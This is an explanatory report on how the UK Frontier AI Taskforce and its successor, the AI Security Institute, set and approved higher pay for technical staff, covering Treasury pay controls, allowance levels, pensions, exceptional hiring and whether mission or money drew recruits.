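# Higher Pay for Technical Staff at the UK Frontier AI Taskforce and AI Safety Institute

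## The Taskforce, its £100 million and the shortage of researchers in government

The Frontier AI Taskforce, which the UK government set up in 2023, was a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It soon turned to testing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, for dangers to public safety and national security. In November 2023 it became the AI Safety Institute (AISI, or the Institute), which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. This testing requires machine-learning researchers, and AI companies were paying them far more than ordinary civil-service salaries allow. The Taskforce and the Institute came to offer technical staff packages of up to £145,000 a year, about half of it as an allowance on top of an ordinary salary.

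### From Taskforce to Institute

Ministers first mentioned the unit in March 2023, in an update of the government's foreign and defence policy, and announced an initial £100 million for it on 24 April. In the UK government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan called it the Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, are AI systems that are trained on huge amounts of text, images or other data and can be used for many purposes. Ministers modelled the unit on the Vaccine Taskforce of the Covid-19 pandemic, which they remembered as a case of government moving quickly with outside experts in charge.

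In June the UK government named an outside expert, Ian Hogarth, as chair. Its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, describes him as the founder of the concert-listings start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and as co-author since 2018 of an annual survey of the AI field. On 7 September the unit became the Frontier AI Taskforce, a change it announced in its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023).

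The Taskforce kept that name for eight weeks. Sunak announced a more permanent AI Safety Institute on 26 October, as Donelan (2023) told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out the new body's functions on 2 November. Hogarth stayed on as chair, and the Taskforce's researchers became the Institute's first staff. Peter Kyle, Technology Secretary in the Labour government that followed, changed "Safety" to "Security" on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new word better fitted the Institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

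Andy Burnham's government broke up DSIT in 2026, and the minister Ruth Anderson told peers that the Institute would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. The "AI Taskforce" mentioned in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) appears to be a newer body, not the 2023 Taskforce.

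### What the £100 million was for

In April 2023 the UK government intended the Taskforce to invest its £100 million in "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", rather than use it as a research budget. The aim was to give British firms something to build and a customer to sell it to. Ministers expected the first pilots in public services within six months. They emphasised healthcare, teaching, productivity and "sovereign" national capabilities, meaning AI capacity that the country controls. The announcement also said the Taskforce would develop safety alongside adoption, but it did not mention a team of government scientists testing other people's models.

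By June the emphasis had moved to safety research, which the UK government described as a key focus for the months before the international AI safety summit that Sunak had decided to host that autumn. In September Hogarth opened the progress report with the case for testing. A model that gets better at writing software may also make cyberattacks easier, and one that gets better at modelling biology may make biological weapons easier to develop. Hogarth argued that somebody has to measure how capable a given model is, and that companies are "marking their own homework" if only their own staff can do it.

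That change of purpose left the Taskforce short of researchers. Procurement needs commercial staff and a budget, but evaluating a frontier model needs people who can design a test for a dangerous ability, attack the model's safeguards (red-teaming), train the model further to see what it can be made to do, and judge whether a poor result reflects the model or the test. The other inputs were already being arranged. The leading companies had promised access to their models. The Taskforce was working with the data science team at 10 Downing Street on computing power, and ministers had separately set aside about £900 million for a supercomputer and a national pool of AI computing.

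The UK government's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, a statement to Parliament on 19 September 2023, still listed three jobs for the Taskforce: building up safety research, strengthening the UK's AI capability, and delivering uses of frontier models in the public sector. Only the safety research passed to the Institute in November, while the other two jobs stayed in DSIT as policy work. The £100 million was therefore not all for researchers, and it would be a mistake to measure their pay against the full sum.

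### What became of the money

Official figures make it hard to tell how much the Taskforce spent, and on what. The National Audit Office's *An Overview of the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* (2024) divides the £13.1 billion that DSIT and its bodies spent in 2023–24 among the broad headings under which Parliament votes money, and the Taskforce has no heading of its own. DSIT later classed its AI work under "support for the digital, broadcasting and media sectors". If it did the same in 2023–24, the Taskforce's costs are part of the £226.7 million under that heading, which also covers broadband and other digital programmes.

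Spending in 2024–25 is also unclear. DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, a memorandum explaining a mid-year budget revision to Parliament, records no research and development spending by the Institute that year, on the ground that the Institute "was established at the start of 2025-26". The Institute had by then existed for about seventeen months. Presumably the date marks when it first received its own line in the research budget, and its earlier costs were recorded elsewhere in the department. None of these figures shows how much of the £100 million had been spent at any point or when it ran out.

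In November 2023 DSIT promised to maintain the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding each year for the rest of the decade, provided the Institute could show it still needed that much. It did not name the sum. The Spending Review of June 2025 put the promised funding at £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In its research plans, DSIT (2025) then allocated £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30, with a separate £66 million for 2025–26. The department described this as enough to maintain current operations. It later raised the 2025–26 figure to £69 million, so the £60 million planned for the current year is a cut of about 13 per cent.

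In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, published on 24 October 2026, the Chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for the Institute but did not say what period it would cover. If it were spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the annual budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million, the same amount as the Taskforce's entire initial funding. Until the Treasury publishes a year-by-year breakdown, only the £60 million a year is confirmed.

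### One researcher among 1,500 civil servants

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT employed roughly 1,500 civil servants. Only one was a frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience in the field. He had paused a PhD to join the department in April after Donelan recruited him. Hogarth's figure covers only DSIT, so it excludes any expertise in bodies such as GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. But DSIT was in charge of AI policy and was about to host the summit.

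Hogarth set this against a remark by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who had said of AI that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". The progress report was partly an answer to Schmidt and partly a recruitment advertisement that twice invited readers to apply. Its measure of success was the collective frontier experience of the Frontier AI Taskforce's researchers, which exceeded 50 years after eleven weeks. The Taskforce planned to enlarge the team by another order of magnitude. Total years of experience are a crude measure, since five mid-career researchers would far outscore one brilliant one, and Hogarth hedged the claim with an "if". Even so, testing the models of several large companies clearly required more than one person.

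Hogarth described the recruits as "some of the hardest people to hire in the world" because of the attention and money then flowing into AI. Hogarth wrote that they had come for the chance to change how society deals with the risks. The report gave no salary figures for the Taskforce or the companies it was competing with for staff.

### What an ordinary civil servant earns

British civil servants are ranked by grade. The lowest grades are administrative assistants and officers, followed by several ranks of executive officer. Grades 7 and 6 come next and cover experienced policy managers and specialists. Above them is the senior civil service, which runs from deputy directors to the permanent secretaries who head departments. A post's grade depends on its responsibilities, and not normally on what the person holding it could earn elsewhere, so the system is a poor fit for researchers who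 manage nobody but whose skills many companies want.

The Institute for Government, a think tank with no connection to AISI, explains in *Civil service pay* that the Treasury is ultimately responsible for pay. It describes two ways of setting pay rises. For the senior civil service, an independent review body gathers evidence and recommends a rise each year, which ministers accept or change. Below that level there is no review body. Ministers, advised by Treasury and Cabinet Office officials, agree annual guidance on how much pay may go up, and each department writes its own pay policy within it. In 2023 departments could raise junior officials' pay by up to 4.5 per cent on average, with up to 5 per cent for the lowest paid, plus a one-off £1,500. Senior officials received 5.5 per cent. A department that wants to exceed the limit has to justify it and get the Treasury's approval, and even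 then a cap applies.

The table shows the resulting median salaries in 2024, a little after the Taskforce's first hires.

| Group | Median salary, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Most junior level | £24,480 |
| All civil servants | £33,980 |
| All DSIT staff | £55,810 |
| Grades 6 and 7, Treasury (lowest among Whitehall departments) | £57,030 |
| Grades 6 and 7, Ministry of Defence (highest) | £63,040 |
| Senior civil service | £88,970 |

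DSIT's median pay was the highest of any department, mostly because it employs few junior staff. Only 2,915 people in the whole civil service, or 0.57 per cent, earned more than £100,000. A package of £145,000 is 2.3 to 2.5 times the median for Grades 6 and 7, and 1.6 times the median for the senior civil service, whose members typically run teams or whole directorates.

Since 2010 median civil service pay had fallen in real terms at every grade, by 11 per cent at the most junior levels and 22 per cent at the most senior. The Institute for Government thinks that some departments have responded by promoting people to raise their salaries, which keeps staff but puts people in senior grades that their skills and duties do not justify. It also found that low salaries had made senior posts less attractive, particularly to outside specialists. The relatively generous civil service pension makes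 up for lower pay in some circumstances, but it does much less for someone considering a job for the next two or three years.

There is less evidence about company pay. Neither Hogarth's progress report nor the September statement to Parliament gives a figure for what AI companies were paying in 2023, although the argument for higher government pay rests on the difference. The government's own later offer provides an indirect measure. If the Institute had to roughly double an ordinary salary with an allowance to compete for researchers, the gap was probably at least that wide. It may have been a good deal wider, since people who care about the work will accept less than a company would pay them. This reasoning assumes that the government paid no more than it had to, which is open to question.

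### Who answered for the spending

The UK government presented the Taskforce as an exception, promising in June 2023 that it would have the "same agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce so that Hogarth could make decisions quickly. Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, an unusually direct reporting line for the head of a new unit.

A background note at the end of the progress report describes the Taskforce as a start-up that "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". In practice it was part of DSIT. The Permanent Secretary, the department's most senior official, was its Accounting Officer, who answers to Parliament for whether spending is proper and gives value for money. DSIT's ministers were accountable to Parliament for the unit, and its costs went into the department's annual accounts. The Taskforce stated that its expenditure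 was subject to the same Treasury controls as other departmental spending. A senior DSIT official oversaw the civil servants who worked alongside the researchers, and reported to the Permanent Secretary.

Under the same note, the department's usual rules on conflicts of interest applied to every appointment. Hogarth had already agreed to sell personal holdings in companies building foundation models or safety tools for them. Recruits also came under the standard business appointment rules, which can delay or restrict the jobs officials take after leaving government. For a researcher who expected to return to an AI company, these restrictions were a drawback on top of the lower salary.

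The same constraints applied after the Taskforce became the Institute. DSIT ran the Institute as one of its own directorates, whereas the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, another recent creation for ambitious science, is a separate public body outside the department. Hogarth's "delegated authority" may have affected his decisions about research, but it did not exempt the Taskforce from the Treasury's controls, which extend to pay.

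## How the higher pay was approved and put together

Two controls applied to the Taskforce's pay in 2023. The Cabinet Office and the Treasury limited how much a department's pay could rise in a year, and a Treasury minister had to approve any pay package of £150,000 or more. Both controls allowed high pay but required DSIT to justify it to people outside the department.

### The limit on a department's pay bill

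The Cabinet Office published its *Civil Service Pay Remit guidance, 2023 to 2024* (2023) on 14 April 2023, ten days before ministers announced the £100 million. The guidance covered every department and agency. In the written answer *Civil Servants*, the Cabinet Office minister Jeremy Quin (2023) had already cited HM Revenue and Customs as a department with a pay deal above the usual limit.

To get such a deal, a department submits a pay flexibility business case. The test applies to the total pay bill, so a large rise for a few people may pass if it barely increases that total. Under the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Pay Remit Guidance 2024 to 2025*, a change to any element of pay counts towards the total. If the total rises by more than the year's limit (5 per cent in 2024–25), ministers in both the Cabinet Office and the Treasury have to agree. They would consider such cases only "in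 very exceptional circumstances", and the Cabinet Office encouraged departments to talk to its officials before starting detailed work.

Several departments were on this route in 2023. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Pay Remit Guidance* (2023), an addendum issued in June, let departments that were preparing a case pay staff the year's one-off £1,500 without waiting for the outcome. The environment department, Defra, submitted its case in the summer. Civil Service World's *Defra pay-flexibility case gets green light* reports that by the time the Treasury and Cabinet Office agreed, Defra's managers were struggling to get the money into December pay packets. The managers admitted that the approved version was "less ambitious" than they had hoped. A unit trying to hire researchers before a November summit could not easily wait that long.

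### The Chief Secretary's approval

The other control applied to individuals. Under HM Treasury's *Guidance for approval of senior pay* (2023), issued in June, the Chief Secretary to the Treasury had to approve any new appointment with total remuneration of £150,000 or more. Base salary, fees, allowances and unusually generous pension terms counted towards the total, but ordinary pension contributions did not. A department therefore could not avoid the threshold by splitting a package into salary and allowance. Bonuses had a separate limit of £17,500. The Treasury treated secondments as appointments, which mattered to a unit that might borrow staff from companies and universities. It also scaled part-time pay up to a full-time equivalent.

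For a department such as DSIT, approval went through these steps:

1. The department identifies a post that might reach the threshold and contacts the Cabinet Office's pay team, bringing in Treasury officials early where that helps.
2. Its Accounting Officer and the appointing minister approve the case.
3. The department sends the Cabinet Office a standard form with the role, the package and the justification.
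4. The Cabinet Office asks for any missing evidence and passes the case to the Treasury's workforce and pay team.
5. The Treasury's own Permanent Secretary approves it. Meanwhile the Cabinet Office may ask the Cabinet Secretary and the civil service's Chief Operating Officer for their views.
6. The Chief Secretary approves or rejects the package.

The Treasury told departments to get approval before advertising a job, and to allow at least three weeks after it received the form. The form required pay comparisons from the public and private sectors, which could not come mainly from head-hunters. These requirements are hard to meet in AI because companies often advertise pay only as "competitive".

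The Chief Secretary could fine a department that broke the rules up to five times the package in question, so an unapproved appointment at £160,000 might have cost DSIT up to £800,000. Even advertising a package above the threshold without approval was a breach.

To speed up hiring for an organisation with many posts to fill, the Chief Secretary could, in exceptional circumstances, delegate authority for a set number of appointments above the threshold. One of the Treasury's typical examples was an organisation that needed several senior employees quickly and could prove that the approvals process was a serious burden. The Taskforce fitted that description fairly well in the summer of 2023. Wanting to pay more was not enough on its own. The Treasury would normally set a time limit, require a report on each appointment, and allow nobody to earn more than the chief executive or more than £300,000.

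### The first adverts with higher pay

The earliest known adverts showing the higher pay came from the Institute, not the Taskforce. In October 2023 the Taskforce advertised on LinkedIn for a senior research engineer and a senior software engineer, but Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* mentions no salary for either job. The article quotes Hogarth's second progress report: "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." By 30 October, when that report was published, the Taskforce had tripled its research capacity. No figures for those recruits' pay have been found.

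The technology news site The Stack reported Institute salaries of £85,000 to £135,000 in *Britain wants Talent*. One of the jobs, Safeguard Analysis Lead, involved heading a team that tests how well the protections built into AI models withstand attack. It paid £105,000 to £135,000, made up of a base salary of £54,710 and an allowance of £50,290 to £80,290, which was almost 60 per cent of the total at the top of the range.

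The article is undated. It describes the Institute as introduced "last week", which would suggest November 2023, but the AI Safety Institute listed the same post as vacant on 17 January 2024, and the adverts may be no older than that. The Taskforce no longer existed on either date. It may have paid similar sums to people it recruited privately, but the documented pay scale belongs to its successor.

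### The package, level by level

By June 2024 the Institute used numbered levels instead of civil service grades. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024) offered £65,000 to £135,000 across Levels 3 to 6. The earliest known advert to list Level 7, at £145,000, is *Research Engineer*, which was for a job on the Institute's control team and was online by April 2025. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, AISI* gives the full pay breakdown for Levels 4 to 6, and its *Expression of Interest* gives the rates for late November 2026.

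| Level | Total package | Base, 2024–25 | Allowance, 2024–25 | Base, late 2026 | Allowance, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £29,280–£39,280 | £40,850 | £24,150–£34,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £42,505–£52,505 | £48,540 | £36,460–£46,460 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £49,195–£59,195 | £63,165 | £41,835–£51,835 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £56,230–£66,230 | £76,475 | £48,525–£58,525 |
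| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £76,475 | £68,525 |

Someone at the top of Level 6 in 2024 earned £135,000, made up of a £68,770 base salary and a £66,230 allowance. Everyone at a level has the same base, so only the allowance varies. Level 7 had the same base as Level 6, so promotion from Level 6 to Level 7 raised only the allowance. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, "technical talent allowance" is a civil service term for money that staff receive in their normal pay and can spend however they like.

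Other parts of government also pay allowances on top of base salary, but smaller ones. When DSIT advertised the software engineering post, the Ministry of Defence was offering a lead technical architect £57,670 plus a digital skills allowance of up to £15,300, or about a quarter of salary. The government's in-house AI team, i.AI, offered a larger allowance. Government Recruitment Service's *Senior Frontend Developer (i.AI)* (2024) listed a London pay range of £61,005 to £89,880, with everything above the minimum paid as an allowance. The Institute's allowance at the top of Level 6 was 96 per cent of base salary.

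Most digital specialists in government come under the digital, data and technology (DDaT) pay framework, which sets out how much departments may add to salaries for particular roles. According to the Institute's adverts, its jobs fall outside the framework because they require "in depth technical expertise in frontier AI safety, robustness and advanced AI architectures". The framework's ceilings therefore do not apply to these jobs, but DSIT needed another source of authority to pay the allowance.

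The Institute's reason for the higher pay suits a researcher who studies how models evade control, but it is weaker for some other jobs on the same pay scale. According to the 2024 software engineering advert, which had the same top rate of £135,000, applicants did not need extensive expertise with AI foundation models. Good software engineers are expensive too, but i.AI was recruiting them at the time for considerably less.

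### Which route the evidence fits

No business case or letter approving these packages has come to light so far, so how they were approved can only be inferred. One may well exist unpublished, since the Treasury's senior pay guidance does not require departments to publish their cases. It might appear in freedom of information releases or in the audited sections on staff costs and fair pay in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Annual report and accounts 2023–24* (2024).

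The evidence best fits a pay flexibility case, or some similar agreement with the Cabinet Office and Treasury under the pay remit rules. Every advertised package was below £150,000, so the Chief Secretary did not have to approve them and DSIT did not need a delegation. The Stack understood that the base salaries came from centrally controlled bands, and their size is consistent with the grades that the remit rules govern, which are those below the senior civil service. The allowances are too large to be routine supplements. The timing is also plausible, because a case submitted in the summer of 2023 that took as long as Defra's would have been decided shortly before the first adverts appeared.

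The other route, a delegation from the Chief Secretary, would have allowed packages well above the ones the Institute advertised. Hogarth's promised "delegated authority" might suggest this route, but nothing found so far connects that phrase to pay.

DSIT probably set Level 7, the top rate, at a single figure of £145,000 to keep it below the 2023 threshold of £150,000 for Chief Secretary approval. Levels 3 to 6 each span £10,000 and start £20,000 above the level below. On that pattern Level 7 would have run from £145,000 to £155,000, and some offers would have needed approval. The £145,000 rate also left some room for later rises, because the 2023 rules let an existing employee cross the threshold without approval through a pay award of up to 9 per cent. An award of that size would have taken a Level 7 researcher to £158,050. This explanation is inferred from the numbers, and DSIT may have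 had another reason for choosing the figure.

### Pensions and the cost to the taxpayer

The government pays employer pension contributions on the base salary alone. *Research Engineer*, an early Institute advert from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, offered a salary of £85,000 with a contribution of £11,473, which is 27 per cent of the £42,495 base. Contributions on the full £85,000 would have been £22,950. The rate has since risen to 28.97 per cent, still applied to the base salary alone.

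A later advert for a research scientist contradicts this. It listed a pension contribution of £24,624 on a salary of £85,000, which is 28.97 per cent of the entire package. The figure probably came from a recruitment template that multiplies the advertised salary by the pension rate. That calculation is correct for ordinary civil servants, but it gives roughly twice the true figure for someone with a technical allowance. An applicant who believed the advert would have overestimated the contribution by about £12,300 a year.

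For a Level 7 researcher in late 2026, the base-only rule reduces the contribution from £42,000 to about £22,200. The pension presumably builds up on the base as well, so a researcher on £145,000 earns roughly the same retirement benefits as a colleague on £76,475. The package is therefore less generous than a fully pensionable salary of the same size, though this may matter little to a recruit who plans to stay for two years.

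The cost of all this was small next to the £100 million. By the spring of 2024 the Institute's technical team had passed 30 researchers, according to AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. Suppose that 30 people were all at the top of Level 5, on £115,000, with the £55,805 base and 27 per cent contribution in Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UX Engineer*:

- Pay comes to 30 × £115,000 = £3.45 million a year.
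- Pension contributions add 30 × £15,067 = £0.45 million.
- The total is about £3.9 million before national insurance, of which the allowances are 30 × £59,195, or about £1.8 million.

The real team had staff at several levels, and some may have been on secondment with different terms. But even 30 people at Level 7 would have cost only about £4.9 million a year on the 2024–25 base. Paying the pension on the allowances too would have added nearly £0.5 million to the £3.9 million.

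The £1.8 million in allowances would add about 2 per cent to DSIT's own pay bill, which would be around £84 million a year for some 1,500 staff at the department's median salary. The average pay rise that year could not exceed 4.5 per cent. It is unclear whether allowances for new recruits count in full towards that limit. If they do, DSIT would have had to give its other staff smaller rises or ask for flexibility, even if the Taskforce's budget could easily cover the allowances.

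### After the threshold rose

The Treasury raised the senior pay threshold from £150,000 to £174,000 in July 2025. HM Treasury's *Guidance for the approval of senior pay* (2025), issued that November, gave departments more freedom to act alone. It set the bonus limit at £25,000 and removed the need for fresh approval of some roles the Chief Secretary had already approved.

In late November 2026 the Institute's top rate, Level 7, was still £145,000, by then £29,000 below the threshold. If the old threshold determined that figure, there must be another reason it has not changed since. The original approval may have fixed the totals in cash, or DSIT may not have wanted to seek approval again. A new case would face tight limits, because the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Pay Remit Guidance 2026 to 2027* requires a department to get Treasury ministers' agreement for any increase above 3.5 per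 cent.

Since 2024–25, the base salary at Levels 6 and 7 has risen by £7,705 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount. New recruits' total pay is therefore unchanged in cash and buys less after two years of inflation, though the switch gives them about £2,230 a year more in employer pension contributions. It is unknown whether existing researchers have received rises on top of these rates.

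During 2026 the Institute was trying to change what it offered staff. In the middle of the year it advertised a job working on the technical allowance, retention and "complex pay proposals". The job paid £44,620, which is less than a Level 6 researcher's allowance. AI Security Institute's *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* describes these areas of work as top priorities for the Institute's Director and Chief Technical Officer.

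The salary for at least one senior post has gone far above the pay ladder. In 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology offered £230,000 for a *Chief Research Officer*, seeking a leading frontier AI researcher who could run and expand a public research institution. The post appears to be at the Institute. A salary that high would normally have needed the Chief Secretary's approval, even under the higher threshold.

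## How researchers were hired and what pay contributed

Higher pay did not speed up hiring. The Institute's candidates were used to starting a job about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission regulates recruitment to the civil service, where departments normally have to appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition. From 2024 the Institute could hire researchers more quickly, on fixed terms and without such a competition.

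### Ways into the team

Hogarth and Rajkumar began hiring for the Taskforce in July 2023. Besides the LinkedIn adverts, they recruited through an online expression-of-interest form and word of mouth. The Taskforce thanked AI researchers who had been "telling their network to join". No record has been found of the legal route by which the 2023 recruits became civil servants, or of how many did.

Some researchers kept their university jobs, including Yarin Gal, the Taskforce's first Research Director and an associate professor at Oxford. Others can come on secondment, meaning their employer lends them to the government temporarily. According to the Institute's adverts, as copied on Jobs Radar, secondees may get different benefits from direct employees.

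The best-documented route is appointment by exception. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 lets the Commission exempt an appointment from fair and open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it or if it allows someone to take part in a government employment scheme. Departments use these exceptions to fill urgent or highly specialist jobs for a fixed period.

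### The class approvals

A department needs the Commission's permission to make an exceptional appointment at or above Pay Band 2 of the senior civil service, normally the level of a director. Asking separately for every researcher would have been slow, so in 2024 the Commission and the Institute piloted class approvals. With a class approval, a department gets permission for several exceptional appointments, under set conditions, before it knows whom it will appoint.

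DSIT argued that the team had to start work fast to meet a strategic goal, and that the department could not find the necessary AI skills elsewhere in government. The Commission restricted the approvals to a small number of people and to certain types of role. Although candidates did not go through open competition, the Commission set conditions on how the Institute chose them, including technical and behavioural interviews.

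The Institute reported regularly to the Commission, which checked that it met the conditions. As the reporting improved, the Commission raised the number of exceptions DSIT could make, and it has since extended class approvals to other organisations. Jade Leung, the Institute's Chief Technology Officer at the time, said the process let the Institute compete for "globally sought-after talent". Kate Owen, the Commission's chief executive, said the process had not lowered standards. Both had reason to call the pilot a success, and neither gave figures for how long hiring now takes at the Institute.

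The Commission publishes the names of the more senior appointees. Its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* covers April to September 2025, with a few notifications from October. It lists 33 appointments across government, 15 of them at the Institute. All 15 were 24-month temporary appointments, while the other 18 were secondments, mostly of lawyers to the competition regulator. The Institute's appointees include a head of alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), several research engineers and a chief information security officer. Four of the 15 are software engineers or lead software engineering work, so the Institute has also used the exception for roles outside specialist safety research.

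The Commission counts a post as Pay Band 2, or director level, if either its grade or its salary reaches that level. For the engineers listed, salary is the likelier reason. Pay in the Institute's 2026 advert for a Director started at £100,000, while packages at Level 5 of the technical scale start at £105,000. The technical allowance therefore probably moved mid-ranking researchers into the band where DSIT needs the Commission's consent to hire without a competition. Without class approvals, higher pay could have slowed hiring.

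The list excludes anyone below Pay Band 2, anyone hired through open competition, and anyone whose name the Commission withheld, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of its staff the Institute hired by exception.

### Who came, and for how long

Hogarth used his progress reports to announce prominent recruits. The table shows six of them.

| Recruit | Came from | Role | Length or terms |
|---|---|---|---|
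| Yarin Gal | Oxford | Research Director | Kept his Oxford post |
| David Krueger | Cambridge | Helped set up the Taskforce | Returned to academia and advocacy after six months |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | Chief Technology Officer from May 2024 | October 2023 to September 2026, then Vice-Chair |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Humane Intelligence, a non-profit she co-founded | Announced as a Research Director in October 2023 | Not continuing in the role by February 2024 |
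| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | Research Director, later Chief Scientist | Started April 2024; announced departure about two years later |
| Chris Summerfield | Oxford | Research Director for societal impacts | Announced February 2024 |

Only Leung and Irving came directly from large AI companies. Three of the others were academics, for whom £145,000 would probably have been a pay rise, so the salary may have helped to attract academics as well as to compete with companies.

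Irving's arrival also mattered to Hogarth because of an earlier conversation. In *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) recalled a potential recruit saying in July 2023 that the Taskforce might get some good people but perhaps never "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Senior researchers attract others, so Hogarth invited readers to apply if they wanted to work with the people he had just named.

### Years of experience and headcount

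Hogarth kept reporting the team's total years of experience until February 2024. From May the Institute gave only headcount.

| Date | Total years of frontier AI experience | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | 1 |
| September 2023 | 50 | Not given |
| October 2023 | 150 | Not given |
| January–February 2024 | 168 | 23 |
| May 2024 | Not given | Over 30 |
| June 2026 | Not given | Over 100 |

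The figures for early 2024 give an average of about seven years of experience per researcher. At that average, the 100 years the team gained between September and October 2023 would represent about 14 people, but a few veterans could also account for much of the increase.

The total also does not show how much time people worked or how long they stayed. An academic who comes in one day a week could add as many years to it as a full-time engineer with the same career. The October figure appeared in the same report that announced the arrival of Chowdhury, whose role ended within about three months, and Krueger left over the same winter. The rise from 150 to 168 may therefore combine larger gains with some losses. Hogarth's second and third reports do not define frontier AI experience either, so it is unclear how many years a professor of cognitive neuroscience would add.

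Headcount is easier to interpret. In February 2024 Hogarth was aiming for 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of the year. That May, the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024) announced an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit there. The Institute's *Director AISI*, a job advert from June 2026, listed over 100 technical staff in an organisation of about 200. A month earlier, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) had put the whole Institute at roughly 100 employees, probably because it counted only the technical staff.

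### Mission or money

Hogarth wrote that the Taskforce could compete on mission but not on pay, and that the hardest part of building the team was persuading leading researchers to join. He added that companies attracted them with prestige and the chance to learn as well as money. The Stack doubted that talk of a mission would be enough to persuade people.

The order of events supports Hogarth's account. The team's combined experience reached 150 years before the earliest known job adverts offering the higher pay, so it grew fastest while the public offer was mostly the work itself. This evidence is weakened because the pay of the first recruits is unknown, some of them were part-time, and a team that needs 20 people can rely on the most committed candidates in a way that a team of 100 cannot.

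Perrigo reported in a TIME profile that Leung took a big pay cut to leave OpenAI, and that she thought it worthwhile because she could help shape how society governs AI. She wanted a body that represents the public, outside the companies that build the models, to make decisions about that governance.

In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gave two main reasons for joining and did not mention pay. He thought progress on AI safety was too slow compared with progress in AI, so governments needed to understand the risks and help companies coordinate. He also expected to have more impact at the Institute than on a company's safety team, because very few senior researchers were doing technical work close to policy. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought the Institute was the better choice. He described leaving company work as a relief, since safety research there can also speed up AI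 development.

The Institute could also offer work that was hard to find elsewhere. Under the agreements Sunak made with the leading companies, its researchers test some models before release. Previously, only the companies' own staff could do this, and their employers had a commercial interest in releasing the models, as TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) points out.

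These accounts seem sincere, but they all come from people who accepted the job. Irving's essay ends by inviting readers to apply, and people rarely discuss their salary in detail in a recruitment essay. This evidence would also leave out anyone who liked the mission but turned the job down because they had a mortgage to pay. Leung and Irving are also unusual because, according to The New York Times, the £145,000 ceiling does not apply to senior leaders. Their decisions are weak evidence of what an engineer in the middle of the pay scale would accept.

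In March 2024 Hogarth described the offer a little differently, telling Reuters that the Institute did "benchmark our salaries against those on offer in industry", although its experts wanted more than a high salary (*Italian watchdog's AI staff struggle spotlights global challenge*, 2024). The benchmarking suggests that the Institute did not recruit on mission alone. As an example of what could happen without competitive pay, the article reported that about a dozen candidates dropped out over pay and other issues when Italy's data protection authority tried to hire four AI experts. Even at the Institute, Reuters found one job on the societal impacts of AI that paid no more than £47,000, while the most senior posts offered up to about $171,000.

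Fudzilla's *UK's AI 'hit squad' can't hire enough staff* (2025) cites data from the salary-tracking site Levels that put pay for OpenAI's software engineers at about $238,000 to $1.34 million. The allowance brings the Institute's top package closer to the bottom of that range, raising it from a base salary of about $103,000 to a total of £145,000 (about $195,000).

| Offer at Level 7 | Shortfall against OpenAI's lowest figure | Shortfall against OpenAI's highest figure |
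|---|---|---|
| Base salary only | 57% | 92% |
| Base salary and allowance | 18% | 85% |

These are American figures for one company, and someone good enough for Level 7 could probably earn more than OpenAI's minimum. Still, the pattern would hold even if the figures were off by a fair amount. The allowance turns a drastic pay cut into a moderate one for a researcher near the bottom of the company's pay range, but it hardly reduces the cut for a top researcher, for whom the mission must have been decisive.

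Company shares widen the gap further. Hogarth, an early backer of Anthropic, told The New York Times that giving up his stake for the job was an "expensive" decision and not a trivial one for someone with a mortgage. The newspaper put Anthropic's value at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and possibly $900 billion by May 2026, growth too large for any civil service allowance to offset.

The mission therefore seems to be why people wanted to join, and pay probably affected how many could afford to. Testing this would require the Institute's records of rejected offers and the candidates' reasons, which it has not published.

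### The Incubator for AI

The closest available comparison is the government's other AI team, the Incubator for AI (i.AI), which builds AI tools for public services. It started in November 2023 with 30 employees and soon planned to reach about 70. It had just over 40 in September 2024 (Trendall, 2024, *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT*) and 46 by June 2025.

i.AI spent £5 million of its £12 million budget in the year to March 2025, according to Fudzilla's summary of a Financial Times report based on a freedom of information request. DSIT attributed the underspend mainly to delays in recruitment. The team's average salary was £67,300, almost double the civil service median but less than half the Institute's top rate.

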